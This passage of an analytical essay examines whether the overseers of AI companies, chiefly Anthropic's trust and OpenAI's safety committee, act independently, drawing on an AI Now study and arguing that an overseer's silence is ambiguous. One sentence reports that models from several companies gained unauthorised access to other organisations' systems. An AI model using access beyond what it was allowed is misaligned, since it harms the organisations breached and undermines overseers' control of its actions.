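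A long search for good directors is defensible, and no public evidence suggests that Anthropic's executives obstructed this one. But the delay weakened the trust without hurting the executives, and trustees who expected a serious conflict with the company would presumably have moved faster.

There is no public record of the trust disagreeing with Anthropic, though it has had occasions to. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, according to Time. The trustees may have agreed that the promise was unworkable, or they may have objected in private.

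In the same month, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept contracts without such limits, and after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered an end to its government contracts. In the discussion of *Why I left Google DeepMind*, one reader says that "pressure won and pledges lost" at Google DeepMind, while ethics won at Anthropic. Another credits Anthropic's structure, saying it gives the final say to a small group of independent trustees.

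That explanation doesn't fit the timing or the trust's powers. The trustees do not approve contracts, and in February 2026 the directors they had elected were not yet a majority of the board. Anthropic's executives appear to have made the decision themselves. The trust may have made the decision easier, since investors could not simply replace the board, but the founders' convictions are a more likely cause.

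The trust's most revealing episode so far is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move to Anthropic's management. He became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, Kahn reports. There is no evidence that he was lenient toward the company as a trustee, but other trustees now know that they could move from a body that chooses the company's directors to a senior job under its chief executive. A rule that trustees must wait two years before working for Anthropic would remove most of this concern and impose little burden.

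Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Their character has not yet been publicly tested. Frazier also found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly leaves decisions about releasing a dangerous model to the board, so even a determined majority might first have to establish that the board had the authority to decide.

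### The AI Now study

Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote the broadest comparison of these companies' conduct for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. The study appeared on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. It sets out the legal structure of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, then examines what each company had done. The companies are useful to compare because they have very similar missions but different structures, and OpenAI has changed its structure twice.

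Lévesque found that the companies all ended up following the market under similar pressure, which suggests that their structures did not matter much. This is probably because AI is so expensive that each of them has to keep raising money. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque expects sales of shares to the public to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, although they would also bring stricter disclosure rules and give activist shareholders a way to influence the companies.

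Other evidence from 2026 supports this. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so neither a controlling charity nor a trust prevented that kind of failure. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google once broadly prohibited military work and now seek it.

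The institute's own ratings provide less clear evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' conduct. The index did not name Anthropic among them, which may reflect a difference between the companies. But no company scored above C- for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

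Lévesque's conclusion is plausible, but her method can't establish it firmly. She studies only three companies, all of which need enormous amounts of capital, so she cannot show how the same structures would work in a company that doesn't. It is also hard to say how much OpenAI's change of legal form affected what it did next, even though its leaders stayed much the same. OpenAI made the change because investors wanted it to, so its weaker structure was partly a result of financial pressure.

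The study also measures what companies did, which may not show an overseer's effect. For example, if managers abandoned a plan because a committee would have refused it, the company's conduct would not show that. Anthropic's trust had a majority on the board for only about a month before October 2026, so its record is a poor test of what the design can do.

Anthropic also gave up government contracts and OpenAI cancelled a major release, both against their financial interest. These decisions count against the claim that the companies resolve every conflict in favour of money. They are weak evidence that the structures work, though, because executives seem to have made both decisions. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), the announcement of the study, makes the more careful claim that corporate structure "alone" does not force companies to keep to their missions, and the evidence supports that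 claim well.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Most of these overseers have taken no visible action most of the time. An overseer may leave its power unused because it agrees with the company, because the company avoids proposals that the overseer would reject, or because the overseer is too weak or poorly informed to object. An effective overseer can therefore have the same public record as an ineffective one.

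It takes many decisions without an objection to provide strong evidence that a committee is not independent. Suppose an independent committee would object to one model release in twenty, and a captive committee would never object. The independent committee would still approve ten releases in a row about 60% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two kinds equally likely should, after ten releases without an objection, put the chance that the committee is independent at about 37%. After about fifty, the chance would fall to 7%. Anthropic's trust has elected four directors in more than two years, so it would take a very long time for a count of its public disagreements to show whether it is independent.

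In the example a captive committee never objects, so a single known objection would show that the committee is not captive. In practice a company might tolerate a few harmless objections to make its committee look independent, so Kolter's two delays are strong evidence of independence only if they harmed OpenAI's interests.

Internal records can usually show why an overseer did not use its powers. If it agreed with the company, its minutes should show that it saw the unfavourable evidence and gave reasons for its decision. If the company anticipated a refusal, there should be drafts that managers changed or proposals they withdrew. If the overseer was weak, the records tend to show late papers, unanswered requests and very short meetings.

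| Overseer | Costliest known action | Silence that needs explaining | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | None | Its entire existence | Whether it met, and what Google asked it |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Dismissed Altman in 2023 | No known refusal of a management proposal since the restructuring | Proposals that managers changed or withdrew |
| SSC | Formally requested two delays | The restart of training in August 2026 | Its papers and minutes from May to September 2026 |
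| LTBT | None | The loosened safety promise; the empty board seat | Its advice to Anthropic, and candidates it rejected |
| California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI in November 2026 | No known action under the restructuring memorandum | Notes of his office's regular meetings with OpenAI |

Some of this would be easy to publish. The SSC could report each year how many models it reviewed, how many it sent back, how long each delay lasted and whether management disagreed. The trust could report how often it advised Anthropic against something and how often the company went ahead anyway. Neither report would have to name a model or reveal a security weakness.
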